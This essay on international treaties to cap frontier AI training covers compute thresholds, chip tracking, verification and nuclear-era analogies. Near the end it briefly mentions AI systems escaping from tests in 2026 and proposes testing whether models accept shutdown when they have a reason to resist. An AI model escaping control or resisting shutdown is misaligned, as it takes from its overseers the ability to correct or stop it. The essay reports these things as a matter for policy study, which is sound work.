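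*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes less strict terms for a limit on computation. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

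Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the members would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. But if a member left to race, the others would have only four months to prepare, and the departing state would still have its chips.

Support for a ban has spread beyond researchers. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be made safe. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department of AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), but an American law would not bind China. In a poll that October, 64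 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*), though they might not accept inspectors from China.

### What a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic figure during training is about 4×10¹⁴. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives

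number of chips = 10²⁶ / (4×10¹⁴ × 8.64×10⁶) ≈ 29,000

At the 2025 price, the chips alone would cost about $900 million. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, so the run would draw roughly 29 megawatts, as much as 24,000 average American homes use.

The same run takes fewer chips if they are newer. Nvidia's B200 has a peak of about 2.25×10¹⁵ operations a second. If 40 per cent of that capacity again goes to useful work, about 12,900 B200s could finish the run in 100 days. A server with eight of them draws at most about 14.3 kilowatts, so all the servers together would draw at most about 23 megawatts. Developers can roughly double the speed again, and so halve the number of chips, by training with less precise numbers.

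Better algorithms matter even more over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how this would affect a 100-day training run for a model as capable as the one in the example.

| Years later | Operations needed | H100s | Power | B200s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | 12,900 | 23 MW |
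| 1 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 9,600 | 10 MW | 4,300 | 8 MW |
| 2 | 1.1×10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW | 1,400 | 3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7×10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1 MW | 480 | 0.9 MW |

After one year, a developer could stay well below a limit of 10²⁶ operations and still produce the model that the limit was meant to catch. To keep up with more efficient training methods, governments would have to lower the limit threefold every year on average, though the transformer design used in today's language models may alone have saved as much computation as about two years of average progress. The MIRI draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days if there is a security risk, after which the council has to approve the change. By contrast, states have never amended the Outer Space Treaty.

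A developer could also make a run less conspicuous by spreading it over a year instead of 100 days, which would reduce the 29,000 H100s to about 7,900. Splitting the 100-day run among ten sites would leave 2,900 chips and 3 megawatts at each. Distant sites exchange data more slowly, which wastes some of the chips' time. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect methods for distributed training to keep improving.

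Large sites create the opposite problem because they might finish a banned run before inspectors could react. Companies now build data centres that draw about a gigawatt, enough to power more than half a million B200s. If all of these chips worked on one run, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in two or three days. Senator Allott had a similar worry in 1967, that the Soviet Union might launch ten bombs before the United States could react. Daley argues that finding a banned run after the model exists gives governments information but comes too late to warn them.

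Developers can also make a model more capable without more training by letting it work longer on each question. A limit on training would not cover this improvement.

### Finding the chips

In 1963 Wiesner wanted to count satellites because a dangerous Soviet force would need many of them. The same logic applies to counting chips, since a few hidden chips do not matter and a significant violation still takes thousands. But the number of chips needed for a given model falls every year, while the number of satellites needed for a quick strike depended on the size of the Earth and orbital speed, which do not change.

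New chips are the easiest to track because only a few companies can make their most important parts. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms produce the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten believe inspectors could follow every new chip from these factories to a declared data centre. They also think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today.

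Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. If a single government had all of those missing chips, it would have enough for more than thirty training runs like the one in the example.

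Satellites can help find large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one small study, a program that searched for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

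Those results also assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government disguised the cooling equipment or placed the chips inside a factory that already used a lot of power, outsiders could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The run in the example needs 29,000. A state would struggle to hide that many, because it would also have to keep the builders, engineers and suppliers quiet, but satellites alone could not rule it out.

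### Checking what the chips do

Finding a data centre does not reveal whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others. Three use technology in or near the chips, and three rely on people. The table adds methods for locating and counting chips.

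| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | How many chips are there, and of what type | Possible now, if the host country agrees |
| Timing a chip's replies to distant computers | Roughly where the chip is | New, and depends on better chip security |
| Security features inside chips | Which software and model ran | Partly in use, but not safe against a determined state |
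| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs research and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | The general kind of work | Needs research and testing |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret sites and false records | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Any of the above | In use, with uncertain results |

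*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes visits as an established but invasive method, and timing a chip's reply to a signal as a novel one that is not invasive. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the sender. But each chip has to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a different machine answer in the chip's place.

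Visits can make up for some of the missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras to check that none are removed, and restrict the cables connecting them. Scher and Thiergart consider the cable restrictions especially promising. Chips running a model for customers need to send only a little text out of the building, while chips training a model together exchange huge amounts of data. A narrow connection would therefore let a cluster serve customers but make it nearly useless for a large training run spread over several sites.

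Whistleblowers could report a secret training run without any new technology. The engineers working on it might fear the result, and the MIRI draft would offer them asylum. This would probably work less well in states that closely watch researchers and their families, because those states can make reporting very dangerous.

All the technical layers check only the machines inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring declared chips cannot prevent researchers from developing better algorithms in a secret data centre and using them to train a model there. Hidden clusters become more dangerous over time because, with better algorithms, fewer chips would be needed to do harm.

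### More assurance and more exposed secrets

Daley accepts that monitoring technology will improve but doubts that this will necessarily make an agreement easier. The argument starts from the transparency-security trade-off and adds two problems that in turn affect it.

To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret government work. Even a simple series of reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store the reports and learn more from them later with better AI, so a cautious government would have to guess what future systems might find in them.

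Governments have to decide how much certainty about compliance is enough, and they cannot settle this with instruments. During the test ban talks, American opponents of a treaty pointed out that the Soviet Union might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. The method could work, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Daley expects the same to happen with AI, since someone can always describe another way to hide a training run.

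A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better sensors can speed up this cycle because they detect both more cheating and more secrets.

Researchers who work on privacy-preserving methods reply that inspectors do not need to see the secrets at all. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one such design:

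1. Devices record the data going in and out of a cluster, and the owner keeps the full records.
2. The inspectors receive only a hash of each record, a short string of characters computed from it. They cannot work out the record from the hash, but if the owner later changes the record, the two no longer match.
3. The inspectors choose some records at random. The owner puts these into a secure computer, which repeats the work and reports only whether it matches what the owner declared.

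Random checks can be effective even if they cover only a small share of the records. Suppose an owner has falsified 1 per cent of its records. Reliable checks of 300 records chosen at random would catch at least one false one about 95 times in 100, and the inspectors would learn almost nothing about the rest.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record a cluster's traffic without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. American and Chinese inspectors, for example, would not trust each other's recording chips. The method does not detect undeclared clusters.

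A zero-knowledge proof would go further. It proves mathematically that a statement is true, such as "this run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations", without revealing anything else. Producing such proofs for AI has been many orders of magnitude slower than the computation itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that the gap is closing for models in use. It describes evidence of how much computation was used in training as a direction for future research, and many of the methods discussed were not yet ready for use at scale.

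Daley welcomes this work and wants filterability, his term for the inspected country's ability to check exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. But he points out that researchers have shown it only for a few limited tasks, and that no promise about official reports can stop a rival from combining them with what its spies already know.

The privacy-preserving methods are the best answer to Daley at declared commercial data centres, where the question is narrow and the owner can keep the records. They help much less with a suspected secret site. If American officials believe a Chinese military base contains 20,000 undeclared chips, a hash is no use, because nobody admits to having the records. Either inspectors go inside or the officials accept the doubt. Daley suggests the two countries test methods together before they negotiate, as scientists did for nuclear tests. That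 work took two decades. The threshold loses two-thirds of its meaning each year, so a similar delay would be far too long.

### What a country would give up

Even perfect monitoring would not make states want a limit. Bombs in orbit added little to what the superpowers could already do with missiles. The most capable AI has no such substitute, and it could help a country write software, break codes, design weapons and run its economy.

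The leading country might also expect its advantage to last. If its models took over most AI research, they could help build better models, which would speed up the research again. Daley acknowledges that a large enough lead might be decisive, in which case the leader would be worse off if it warned its rival. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, calls the possible gain from breaking an agreement "tremendous" if the system does what its makers want.

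A lead may not last. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and rivals can copy published methods, hire away researchers or steal a model's weights. A country with a much better model would also need time to turn the model's ideas into weapons and factories. But a government that is unsure whether a lead would last may still refuse a limit, because it fears that its rival would cheat and win.

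The orbital ban also cost businesses almost nothing, since no company wanted to sell bombs in space. AI chips, by contrast, serve hospitals, banks and shops as well as armies. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models and would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean forgoing benefits and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Daley's agreement would let development continue, so it would cost much less but also do less to prevent a dangerous model.

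A cap would also affect the leader and the follower differently. After 1963, the Soviet Union could still catch up by building more missiles. A ban on larger training runs could keep China behind the United States, or it could let China catch up in smaller steps while the United States stood still. Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its lead under their draft. Each government could therefore see the same limit as favoring the other.

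### A weapon that nobody controls

Supporters of a ban answer that a superintelligent system is not worth having if its makers cannot control it. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. Manheim argues that a system that respects agreements might refuse to reward a government that broke one to build it, and that its makers could not trust a system that cares nothing for agreements.

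If this is right, a country would gain little by cheating, as with bombs in orbit. But loss of control is a probability, not a certainty, and a government may accept some risk of it for a large gain. Suppose that being the only country with a controlled superintelligence is worth 30, facing a rival who has one is worth −30, and losing control is worth −100 to everyone. If both countries build, each has an equal chance of coming first, so the gain from leading and the loss from trailing cancel out on average. These figures are invented to show how the best choice changes with the risk of losing control.

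| Chance of losing control | Both refrain | Only we build | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | +17 | −10 | −37 |
| 30% | 0 | −9 | −30 | −51 |

At 10 per cent, each country does better by building, regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built. At 30 per cent, a country that expects its rival to refrain will refrain too, because building alone brings an expected loss. It will still build if it expects its rival to build, since refraining would not protect it from the rival's system. This resembles the situation with orbital weapons in 1963, when a promise could help as long as each side believed the other.

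With the values in the table, a government would choose not to build once the risk exceeded about 23 per cent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Most of those estimates are too low to stop a government from building. But a government might reasonably consider extinction far worse than the table's loss of 100. If it put the loss at 1,000, a risk of 3 per cent would be enough to stop it.

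The argument would therefore persuade Washington and Beijing only if each believed that the risk was large compared with the possible gain, and that better engineers or tighter security would not remove it. Each would also have to believe that the other saw the danger in the same way, because an American president who thought that China expected to control its system would still fear that China would race to build it. They would need to agree on roughly where the danger begins, because models just below that point would be extremely useful and would probably remain under control. A general may see each further improvement as a better weapon, even though it slightly raises the risk of losing control.

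Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. The escape of AI systems from tests in 2026 is evidence that control can fail, but developers can describe such failures as faults to fix.

In 1962 Soviet engineers could use their own knowledge of rockets and orbits to check Gilpatric's claim that orbital bombs were a poor weapon. Nobody has an equally trusted way to calculate whether a future AI system will obey its makers. American and Chinese researchers could look for one by running the same experiments on their own models, such as testing whether a model accepts shutdown when it has a reason to resist. If both found that control became less reliable as models improved, each government would have evidence from its own scientists and would not have to rely on its rival's claims.
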